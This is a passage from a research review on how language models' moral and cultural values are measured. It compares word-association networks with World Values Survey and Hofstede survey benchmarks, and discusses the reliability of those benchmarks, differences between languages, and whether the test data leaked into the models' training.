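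### Agreement about good and disagreement about bad

Xiang and colleagues added up each word's scores on the five foundations to get a single score, then rescaled the totals to make the two networks comparable. The table lists the five words with the highest scores and the five with the lowest.

| | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive | church (62), religion (53), God (48), priest (37), holy (35) | church (52), kindness (41), religion (40), priest (36), prayer (34) |
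| Most negative | disgusting (−28), traitor (−27), vomit (−27), hurt (−26), dirty (−26) | betrayal (−43), prejudice (−38), cheating (−37), disgusting (−36), discrimination (−33) |

Four of the ten most positive words are the same in both networks, and the others are similar (for example, "kind" for people and "kindness" for Llama). Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the historical importance of Christianity in the Western texts that Llama was trained on.

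The agreement hides some differences. For example, people responded to "religion" with "war" and "fear", and to "priest" with "pedophile", but Llama gave none of these responses. These are among the clearest evaluative associations in the data, but they barely affect the totals, because "religion" and "priest" also have strong links to "God", "church" and each other. A word can therefore score highly because it belongs to a cluster of positive words, even when many people have mixed feelings about it.

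Only "disgusting" is among the ten most negative words in both networks. Six of the ten human words, including "vomit", "gross" and "sick", relate mainly to sanctity. Nine of Llama's ten relate mainly to fairness, and even "disgusting" counts as a fairness word in its network.

The bodily and social lists reflect different habits of association at least as much as different moral priorities, so they don't show that people consider vomiting worse than discrimination. People tend to answer "vomit" with synonyms such as "puke" and "barf", or with "gross", which expresses disgust. Llama more often names symptoms and causes, such as "nausea", "hangover" and "poisoning", which have less to do with morality. Words for social wrongs show the opposite pattern. Llama answers "prejudice", "discrimination" and "racism" with one another, so their negative scores reinforce each other, while people's responses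 to these words are more varied.

Some words have a positive score in one network and a negative score in the other.

| Cue | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| politician | −6.60 | 6.50 |
| immigrant | −0.62 | 1.10 |
| homosexual | −0.55 | 1.03 |
| abortion | −0.45 | 1.50 |
| capitalist | −0.16 | 0.97 |
| jail | 0.06 | −3.15 |
| plastic | 0.19 | −1.25 |
| snob | 1.15 | −0.32 |
| Soviet | 2.27 | −0.44 |

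The volunteers' network gives "abortion" a score of −0.45, which is practically neutral given that "church" scores 62 and "disgusting" scores −28. This weakens the evidence for a political difference in the first five rows, where Llama seems more favourable than the volunteers to abortion, immigrants and gay people. The volunteers' network also gives "snob" and "Soviet" positive scores, both further from zero than its score for "abortion", although few Americans or Britons would use "snob" as a compliment. If the method makes errors of that size, it can't establish that people and Llama disagree about abortion. Only "politician" has scores well away from zero in both networks.

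Some of the errors probably arise because the calculation doesn't distinguish between kinds of links. If people respond to "bad" with its opposite, "good", the link passes a positive score to "bad", as if the two words were synonyms. A version that recognised opposites and reversed the sign of those links might give more believable results.

### Emotion and concreteness in English and Mandarin

Several of the words with the most negative moral scores in the human data, such as "pain" and "sick", describe things that are unpleasant but not morally wrong, so the moral score might be little more than a measure of unpleasantness. Ramezani and colleagues compared moral polarity (how far a concept's moral associations lean positive) with valence (how pleasant the concept is) for 20,788 concepts. The correlation was 0.445, so the two overlap but are far from interchangeable, and emotion is worth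 measuring separately.

Researchers measure how emotional or concrete word associations are by looking up each response in lists of thousands of words that people have rated for valence, arousal or concreteness, then averaging the ratings. Xiang and colleagues did this for responses to the 50 most negative cues for each moral foundation and concluded that human associations are more emotional and more concrete than Llama's.

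Human responses named something concrete more often than Llama's did for every moral foundation. For the fairness cues, 24 per cent of human responses did so, compared with 12 per cent of Llama's. For sanctity, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent.

The evidence on emotion is weaker. Xiang and colleagues counted a response as emotional if it appeared anywhere in the emotion ratings, which cover nearly 14,000 words, including ordinary ones such as "pumpkin". By this measure, people gave more emotional responses than Llama (66 against 55 per cent across all the negative words), but that may mean only that Llama used more words missing from the ratings. Average arousal is a better measure. It was higher in people's responses for sanctity and in Llama's for authority, with no significant difference for the other three foundations.

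Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to Mandarin. For each test cue, they took the top ten responses and found the median of their ratings. The table summarises these medians, with valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 9 and concreteness from 1 to 5. The last two columns describe the models after the researchers trained them to produce human association lists in the same language.

| Measure | People | Llama, untuned | Qwen, untuned | Llama, trained | Qwen, trained |
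|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English valence | 5.51 | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.54 | 5.48 |
| English arousal | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| English concreteness | 3.64 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Mandarin valence | 5.39 | 5.34 | 5.35 | 5.43 | 5.41 |
| Mandarin arousal | 5.38 | 5.26 | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.37 |
| Mandarin concreteness | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.58 | 3.52 |

The untuned models' responses were close to people's in valence and arousal, but more abstract in both languages. Training made their valence statistically indistinguishable from the human level and closed most of the gap in concreteness.

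The abstractness of models' associations may depend partly on the task. Rodriguez and colleagues asked for quick associations, analysed only the first, and found little difference in concreteness between people and models. Liu and colleagues asked for comprehensive lists, which could encourage a model to produce general terms.

The close match in valence can also mask large differences between individual cues that cancel out. People answered "Halloween" with pleasant words such as "candy" and "party", for a median valence of 7.00. Untuned Llama added "monster", "skeleton" and "spider", and its median was 4.59. The difference was reversed for "emotions", where people mostly gave words such as "sad", "anger" and "cry" (2.83), while Llama gave "empathy", "compassion" and "joy" (6.90).

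These examples also show that the valence of a response can differ from the person's opinion of the cue. "Skeleton" is an unpleasant word, but someone who gives it as a response to "Halloween" may love the holiday. Valence ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of evaluative associations.

Comparisons between the two languages are riskier still. In the table, arousal (how exciting a word is) is 5.38 for Chinese associations and 4.24 for American ones, but the gap could come entirely from how the two groups of raters used their scales. Chinese raters used a scale from 0 to 4, which Liu and colleagues stretched to match the English one, and different people rated different words.

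Many Chinese responses had no rating at all. The table shows the share without a concreteness rating.

| Language | People | Llama, untuned | Qwen, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.9% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Mandarin | 48.3% | 69.4% | 59.3% |

Llama's concreteness score in Mandarin is therefore based on only about three in ten of its responses. The missing words are not a random sample, because the Chinese list covers only two-character words. It leaves out everyday one-character words, such as 饭 (a meal, or cooked rice) and 光 (light), as well as four-character idioms. If people and models use such words at different rates, the comparison could be wrong in either direction. Collecting ratings for the missing responses would show whether it is, and would be much cheaper than collecting new associations.

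### English moral categories in other languages

Emotion ratings come from speakers of the language being studied, but the moral dictionaries are mostly in English. Researchers who want to score associations in another language usually start by translating one, and versions exist in Japanese, Turkish, Portuguese and Chinese. A translated dictionary keeps the original five categories and most of the original word choices, so it can show how strongly speakers of another language associate a cue with those categories, but not whether they would have divided morality the same way.

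The usual way of validating a translation doesn't solve this problem. In *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018) asked Japanese participants to describe situations that followed or violated each of the five foundations. The dictionary assigned the descriptions to the right foundations. But the researchers had supplied the foundations, so participants couldn't show that they would have chosen others. For harm and fairness, people who scored higher on a moral questionnaire also used more of the dictionary's words. The paper reports no such link for loyalty, authority or sanctity, the foundations where one might expect culture to matter most.

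Other evidence suggests that the categories don't fit every population equally well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites questionnaire research in which the relationships between the foundations varied substantially across societies. It also found that loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in the internal activity of all 14 models it examined. A difference between a person's and a model's scores on those two foundations might therefore mean little.

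Adding local words to a translated dictionary has limited benefit. In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2026) compared several ways of identifying moral foundations in Chinese texts, some of them scenarios written by native speakers. A Chinese dictionary performed worse than translating the texts into English and applying the best English tools, and both approaches lost cultural information. Language models did best, especially after training on labelled examples, but they too could miss nuances of values distinctive to Chinese culture. Using a language model to score associations would also make the comparison circular, because one model's representation of Chinese morality would be the standard for judging another's.

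Translation can affect a study's conclusions as well as its accuracy. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated the extended dictionary into five languages and used it to measure the moral language in dilemmas. In four of six languages, models were more likely to call an action permissible when the dilemma contained more words about care. A second analysis instead used moral values that people had reported in their own languages, and care had no significant effect in any of the six. The two analyses used different dilemmas and measures, so translation may not be the only reason their results differ.

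Ramezani and Xu made the main attempt to score human associations outside English, using Google Translate to produce Dutch and Spanish versions of their dictionary. They calculated the share of moral responses to issues such as abortion and compared it with answers to the World Values Survey. In English, Dutch and Rioplatense Spanish, the association scores predicted the survey results better than every language model they tested except GPT-4. The match was weakest in Rioplatense Spanish, perhaps because Google Translate doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of Spanish.

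This is encouraging, but the study tested only how strongly each population moralises an issue, not whether it approves. The researchers ignored the sign of the survey answers, so a country that firmly accepted abortion and one that firmly condemned it could have received the same score. The Dutch comparison also mixed two populations. Most of the people who gave the associations were Belgian, but the survey answers came from the Netherlands because the survey doesn't cover Belgium.

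Ramezani and Xu also used the Rioplatense data from before and during the pandemic to look for changes in moral associations. They found new moral associations for 43 of 107 pandemic-related words (40 per cent), such as "protocol", and for 64 of 150 control words (43 per cent), but the increases were larger for the pandemic words. Translation problems affect this comparison less, because they scored both periods with the same translated dictionary.

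No published study appears to have calculated such moral scores from the Mandarin norms, or from a model's associations in any language other than English. A translated English dictionary would miss some moral associations. For example, a Chinese speaker who answers "green" with "hat" may be thinking of infidelity, but "hat" is not a moral word in English, so its translation would add nothing to the score. Researchers could ask Chinese speakers which responses in SWOW-ZH express approval or disapproval, and use their judgements, rather than an English list, as the seeds for the same spreading calculation.

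## How survey benchmarks measure a model's values, and how reliable they are

Association networks give only indirect evidence of what a model approves of, because a researcher has to infer approval from words such as "church" or "betrayal". Most research on the cultural values of language models uses a more direct method, which is to give a model survey questions that people have already answered and compare its answers with theirs.

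### From a survey question to a distance

Survey benchmarks usually take their questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) or from the Values Survey Module of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. The latest completed round of the WVS ran from 2017 to 2022 and had 294 questions. In some, people rate actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Hofstede's module grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company. It has 24 questions, such as how important it is to have few desires, each with five possible answers. Simple formulas turn the answers into scores on six dimensions, including individualism, indulgence and long-term orientation.

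Researchers compare a model with a country by looking at how their answers are distributed across a question's options. For the country, this is the share of respondents who chose each option. For the model, researchers either read the probability it assigns to each option or ask the question many times and count the answers, as they do with word associations.

The WVS question about whether freedom or equality matters more is a simple example. The table uses the shares Liu and colleagues give for the two countries and for untuned Qwen.

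| | Freedom | Equality | Earth mover's distance from Qwen | Jensen-Shannon distance from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untuned | 83% | 17% | – | – |
| United States | 77% | 23% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| China | 34% | 66% | 0.245 | 0.43 |

The earth mover's distance treats each distribution as a row of heaps of earth, one for each option, and measures the least work needed to turn one row into the other. Work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels. Turning Qwen's answers into the American ones means moving 0.06 of the total from "freedom" to "equality", and turning them into the Chinese ones means moving 0.49. Liu and colleagues' formula halves these amounts, giving the 0.03 and 0.245 in the table.

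If the options have an order, as on a scale from "very important" to "not at all important", the work is easy to calculate:

work = |*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + …

Here *F*₁ is the share of the first group that chose option 1, *F*₂ is the share that chose option 1 or 2, and so on. *G* is defined the same way for the second group.

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions and *M* is their average, it is

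√(½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) over all the options. For Qwen and the United States, the average is 80 per cent freedom and 20 per cent equality. The two divergences are 0.0042 and 0.0039, and the square root of their mean is 0.06. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence alone, it never becomes infinite, because the average includes every option that either group chose.

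The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. Suppose that everyone in a country calls religion "very important", the first of four options. A model that always answers "rather important" and one that always answers "not at all important" would both have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1 from that country. The earth mover's distance would be one step for the first model and three for the second, so it is better for rating scales.

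On freedom and equality, Qwen is closer to the United States by either measure, although a Chinese company built it. Both measures also depend on how varied a model's answers are, so models that repeat themselves look less like any population in which people disagree. For example, a model that chose freedom every time would always agree with the American majority, but its earth mover's distance from the United States would be 0.115, almost four times Qwen's.

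### GlobalOpinionQA and the cultural map

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic combined questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. When they asked a model these questions in English, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country could bring its answers closer to those of people there, but could also produce stereotypes. Asking in Russian, Turkish or Chinese did not consistently make its answers more like those of people who speak these languages.

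*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2023) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten survey measures to two coordinates. The measures cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, attitudes to homosexuality and abortion, an index of political priorities, and an index of the qualities people want in children. Principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of these measures that capture most of the variation between countries. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

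All five models gave answers close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to those from many countries, but differences remained. Tao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on the English prompts and their exact wording, and that survey answers might not generalise to other uses of a model. Later studies have examined both the language and the wording.

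### Asking in other languages

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, one of the larger multilingual studies, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Dutch with the Netherlands and Hindi with India. The questions include all 24 from Hofstede's module and 39 from the WVS. First-language speakers checked and corrected the translations. The researchers ran each prompt 12 times, for a total of 332,640 responses.

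The researchers found that a model might not answer as a person. Asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure. They therefore excluded answers to prompts that didn't specify whose perspective to take. In the remaining prompts, they told the model to answer either as a human or as a person from a particular country.

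The table gives the average correlation between the models' scores and the human scores across the 11 countries, for four of Hofstede's dimensions.

| Dimension | As a human, local language | As a local person, local language | As a local person, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

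With only 11 countries, a single model's correlation has to reach about 0.6 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the smaller correlations are weak evidence. But naming the country clearly helped more than using its language. Across the whole study, naming the country and using its language together was no better than naming the country in English.

One explanation is that models have learned what English-language writers believe about other countries, and some answers support this. When answering as a Dutch person, Gemini described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. When answering as a Russian, Llama began several replies with "Comrade". A high correlation for individualism may therefore reflect a country's reputation, and is weak evidence of the values a model expresses when the prompt names no country.

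The models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt. People in these four countries gave similar answers to one another, so these are not four separate findings. American, French and Chinese models leaned in much the same way. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but consistently progressive ones on some questions of social tolerance. Human views on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied greatly between the countries surveyed, with a standard deviation of 59 per cent of the average rating. The figure for the models was 10 per cent when only the language of the prompt changed.

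Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, reached a similar result with a different method. They asked GPT-4o-mini moral questions from the WVS and its European counterpart in the languages and wording that interviewers had used in each country. The model's answers varied between languages but matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between Western and other countries were smaller in the model's answers than in people's. On bribery and tax evasion, its answers hardly differed from country to country.

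A correlation between a model and a country needs a baseline, because countries resemble one another. In the data that Rystrøm and colleagues used, the shares of people favouring each position mostly correlate between countries at 0.7 to 0.95. A model that had learned only which positions are popular almost everywhere would correlate well with every country, so the useful comparison is which country a model matches best, and by how much. The researchers also measured how consistent repeated answers to the same questions were. Repeated samples of the human data correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. The models were less consistent, especially outside English, so some apparent differences between languages may be noise.

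Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tried to separate the effect of language from such noise. They took 24 statements from the European Values Study, each with five possible answers, in professional survey translations into eight languages. They presented the answers in all 120 possible orders, marked them with letters or numbers, and used three slightly different endings to the prompt. Across the eight languages, this made 5,760 versions of each statement. They took the most probable option as the model's answer. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided this shortcut because some models write a different answer more than half the time.

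Of more than 30 models, only seven gave the same answer often enough for further study. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer in 59 per cent of versions on average, or 77 per cent if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer. To compare the causes of variation, Labat and colleagues calculated how much knowing the language or the order of the options reduces uncertainty about an answer. They corrected for the fact that a factor with many variants, such as the 120 possible orders, can seem informative by chance. After this correction, language mattered more than order in all seven models. Before it, the two mattered about equally. For Llama 3.1 70B, knowing the language removed 0.19 bits of uncertainty and knowing the order removed 0.21, out of a possible 1.58. For Qwen2.5 72B, the uncorrected figures were 0.28 and 0.24.

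The effect of language also depended on the question. All seven models, in all eight languages, most often rejected the idea that men should have priority over women for jobs. They nearly always agreed that homosexual couples make equally good parents. But when asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B usually agreed in two languages, disagreed in three and was neutral in three. Answers also varied by language on questions about the duty to care for sick parents and the duty to have children.

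Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harmful statements may have made their answers on discrimination and the environment consistent across languages, but not their answers on work and family. If so, a benchmark's results depend largely on which questions it includes. The same model would appear to hold one set of values in every language on a survey about tolerance, but several on a survey about family duties. The study doesn't compare the models with human respondents, so it doesn't show whether a model that answers differently in Czech answers as Czechs do.

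Newer models still have this problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions derived from the WVS, and reported that prompt framing strongly affected how well a model's answers matched those of a country's people. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always toward those of the people who live there.

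### Whether the answers are stable

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind survey benchmarks.

The first assumption is stability, meaning that trivial changes to a question don't change the answer. The researchers asked the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying whether the options were in ascending or descending order and whether the models had to answer with a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

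They also looked for values in the models' decisions about job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Preferences also changed when the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This is weaker evidence of instability, since people in those roles might reasonably prefer different letters.

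The second assumption is that a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only a few, the groups were close to random. A model that resembles Japan on individualism may therefore resemble another country on the other dimensions. The same was true of human scores, which is a reason to distrust short surveys in general.

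The third assumption is steerability, meaning that a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country do. The researchers told the models to answer for each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. When software optimised the prompt on half of the human data, the ratio was still 1.94. Part of this gap probably arises because a model has to pick one option, while a country's average can lie anywhere between two. An ordinary citizen would also be far from the national average on many questions.

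The clearest example in the paper concerns an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. That claim came from a test that made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they offered four options without a neutral one. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choice may have created the preference, or the neutral option may have let the model avoid expressing one. Neither format alone can show which explanation is correct, so a benchmark that uses only one format gives incomplete evidence about the model's values.

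### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the cultural map exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They asked the ten questions in 30 wordings, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Separately, they repeated one wording ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

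(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 wordings. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Among the other 117, noise exceeded signal in 49, or 42 per cent, and was more than twice as large in 14, with a highest ratio of 5.56. The question about abortion was the least reliable by this measure. More capable models weren't always steadier. For GPT-4o, noise exceeded signal on six of the ten questions, compared with only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

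The name σ_culture is misleading because this "signal" is the spread between models, which has no direct connection with human cultures. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.2 over repeated runs and 0.6 over wordings. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2.0, the ratio is 0.4 and the model passes. If the other models agree with it more closely, so that the standard deviation of the averages is 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the same model fails, although its answers haven't changed. If twelve models all expressed the same culture perfectly, the signal would be zero. The spread between countries, which Khan and colleagues used in their test of stability, would be a better denominator for judging cultural resemblance.

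Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a higher total than the usual formula for independent sources, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. The ratio describes a single answer to a single wording, and averaging over 30 wordings, which their data allow, would reduce the noise considerably. The result is a strong argument against studies that ask each question once, but a weaker one against surveys that vary the wording and average the answers.

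Changing only the tone of the prompts moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. With neutral prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about three units apart, although the same company built both. Yet all ten models that could be placed on the map were on the self-expression side, including the Chinese ones. This stricter test therefore supports the finding that models generally lean towards Western values, at least in English, the only language the researchers used, but it doesn't support claims as specific as a particular model being closer to Sweden than to Canada.

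Refusals cause a different kind of error. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings. AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, refused the question about national pride, so the researchers couldn't place it on the map or test whether that training had moved it towards Arab countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté got usable answers to 93.5 per cent of their prompts overall, but to only 77 per cent of those they gave GPT-4. Questions about national pride and abortion had the lowest rates in their study too. These topics are among those that divide countries most, so leaving them out makes a model's cultural position harder to determine.

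Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad initially changed "How important is God" to ask about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes declined the original question. The typical noise-to-signal ratio for the new wording was 1.45, the highest of any question. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

Even a stable answer might not express a value. A model could rate abortion the same way however the question is worded because its developers trained it to, and then behave differently when a user asks for advice. The noise-to-signal ratio tests only what psychologists call reliability, whether a test gives consistent results, and not validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to.

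### Whether surveys measure the right thing

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that survey statistics are the wrong target for cultural alignment. In their view, a culture is what a group recognises as its own. Surveys divide people by class and education, which often have nothing to do with that recognition. Portuguese people enjoy fado music, for example, whatever their education. They also object that matching one population's statistics would tie a model to a single culture, when it might handle several.

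Their alternative is a set of 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions don't name the country, so a model has to assume the right context. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese, answered 40 per cent correctly, compared with 26 per cent for the original Llama. On a more conventional set of questions that did mention Portugal, Gervásio scored 52 per cent and Llama 50 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 per cent of the new questions correctly, but 78 per cent when a prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context. Gemini evidently had much of the knowledge but didn't apply it by default.

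These questions are a good test of cultural knowledge, but they don't measure values. The guidelines for writing them exclude matters of opinion, and give the debate over legalising abortion as an example. A model could know everything about fado and still disagree with most Portuguese people about family or religion. The objection about class and education is also less damaging to surveys than it seems, because a survey records disagreement within a country and a distance measure can take that disagreement into account. The argument does show that "cultural alignment" covers at least two things, knowing a culture and sharing its values, and that a good score on one is not evidence of the other.

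Surveys have some advantages over word associations for measuring values. The WVS and its European counterpart cover 92 countries with samples that, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, are nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion. Their questions also measure approval and disapproval directly. For example, about 8 per cent of Danes oppose abortion, compared with nearly 40 per cent of Americans. Counting responses to the cue "abortion" could not establish this, because someone who answers "hospital" may hold either view.

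Surveys also have the advantage of asking people in every country what is meant to be the same question, but translations differ. The English questionnaire refers to "having casual sex". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the German version describes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version describes sex outside a formal relationship such as marriage. People answering in German and Arabic who give different ratings may therefore be judging different behaviour. Interviewers in Egypt and Iran didn't ask this question or the one about prostitution.

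Hofstede's module has fewer of these strengths. Its data first came from employees of one company. The published country scores also include a constant whose value is not public, so researchers can check whether a model ranks countries in the right order, but not whether its score for any one country is correct.

### How association tests compare

Word-association tests avoid several problems with surveys. They have no answer options to reorder, no scale and no neutral answer, and a single word should be less likely to trigger a refusal than a question about abortion. These advantages don't make the results reliable, and researchers have tested association methods less strictly than surveys. Xiang and colleagues measured how consistent Llama's responses were over repeated runs, and Rodriguez and colleagues compared four temperatures. Both tests measured random variation under a fixed prompt.

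The little evidence available suggests that scores may be sensitive to a prompt's wording. When Dai and colleagues replaced their unfinished sentence with instructions, Llama's score on the American norms rose by about 18 points, as much as the original gap between its American and Chinese scores. But the new prompt also named a culture, so the rewording may not explain the whole increase.

No published study appears to have given a model the same cues with dozens of equivalent wordings of the instructions and compared the variation in its responses with the differences between populations. Researchers could do this fairly easily by writing 30 versions of the instructions, collecting a model's responses to each, and calculating how well each set of responses matches the American and the Chinese norms. If the model matched the same population better in nearly all versions, the result would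 not depend on the wording.

| | Value surveys | Word-association tests |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Stated judgements and priorities | Links between concepts, only some of them evaluative |
| Human sample | Nationally representative in the WVS; originally one company's employees in Hofstede's module | Volunteers, mostly women where figures exist |
| Languages | Dozens, covering 92 countries in the WVS and its European counterpart | Six with published Small World of Words norms |
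| Matching between languages | The same questions, with some differences in translation | Separate cue lists, from which researchers select shared cues |
| Prompt sensitivity | High in several systematic tests | High in one comparison, with no systematic test |
| Typical missing data | Refusals on controversial topics | Rare responses that the model never gives |
| Scoring | Distances or correlations over a few fixed answers | Overlap between open-ended responses, or ratings of the response words |

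## Whether models have already seen the norms and the surveys

Xiang and colleagues used word associations partly to avoid well-known moral questionnaires that may be in models' training data. But the human associations they used for comparison are public too. The English file on the Small World of Words download page dates from October 2018, and the project reports that over 2,000 researchers have downloaded the data. Meta released Llama 3.1, the model in the study, in 2024, after training it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which could have included the norms.

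A model could match the norms in three ways. It could have memorised the published tables. It could have read papers that quote them and learned that people often answer "church" with "steeple". Or it could have learned from ordinary writing by the same speakers that churches have steeples. A word-association test should measure only the third kind of learning. A model that reproduced the tables would resemble the SWOW volunteers on the cues in those tables, but its responses would reveal little about how it connects ideas elsewhere.

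It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Suppose a model answered the Slovene cue "resnica" (truth) with "ni plenica" (is no diaper), as one volunteer did. Ordinary learning probably wouldn't explain such an odd response, but the model need not have read the data file, because the phrase also appears in Vintar and Javoršek's paper. Searching the training data for copied passages wouldn't always help. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a commonsense-reasoning benchmark, points out that such searches require full access to the data and can miss rephrased text.

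### What models remember of questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models had memorized four questionnaires. The researchers gave each model the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asked for the exact wording. A separate program scored how close the reply was in meaning to the real item, with 1 for identical. For comparison, the researchers also scored a general definition of the trait or value that the item measures. In another test, they hid the most important word of each item and asked the models to supply it. The table gives averages over all models.

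| Questionnaire | Similarity of the model's version | Similarity of a general definition | Hidden words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (personality) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34% |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57% |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Short Dark Triad (antisocial traits) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31% |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for the personality and values questionnaires. The averages in the table don't support this very well, since the models' versions were hardly closer to the real items than a general definition was. Some individual models came much closer. GPT-5 scored 0.67 on the personality questionnaire and recovered 84 per cent of its hidden words, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised the text.

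The models were also good at working out how the questionnaires are scored. When the researchers asked for the answer that would produce a particular score on a five-point scale, the models missed by 0.45 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers. But this doesn't require memory, because a model can infer from the meaning of "reserved" that agreeing with "I see myself as someone who is reserved" should lower a score for extraversion.

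The moral questionnaire, which matters most to Xiang and colleagues' argument, showed the weakest signs of memorised wording. The study's two Llama 3.1 models, both much larger than the one Xiang and colleagues used, also had the lowest average similarity scores of all 21 models (0.10 and 0.16). So for Llama at least, there is little evidence that the questionnaires were badly contaminated, or that switching to word associations avoided much contamination.

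Comparisons with the World Values Survey would be distorted if a model had memorized the published results, a possibility Han and colleagues did not test. Memorizing the questions alone would not reveal how Danes or Egyptians answered. Memorized results would help most when the prompt names a country. This might explain why naming a country worked so well for individualism in the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, since Hofstede's country scores appear in many textbooks and articles.

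Researchers could ask a model to predict the results of a new survey round before publication. But values usually change slowly, so a model that had memorized the previous round would predict the new one fairly well. Questions on which a country's answers had shifted sharply would be the most informative.

### Evidence from word ratings and data files

The closest evidence on word norms comes from ratings of qualities such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, asked three GPT models and one Gemini model to rate 390 English words on 11 scales, ten times each. For the newer models, about half of the correlations between model ratings and published human averages were above 0.9. The researchers then looked for signs that the models were recalling those averages.

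The researchers found reasons to doubt that the models had already seen the norms. The published averages have two or more decimal places, and the prompt invited decimals, but the models mostly answered in whole or half numbers. The models' ratings also matched people's less well on scales with vague definitions, such as dominance, although the published numbers for those scales are just as precise.

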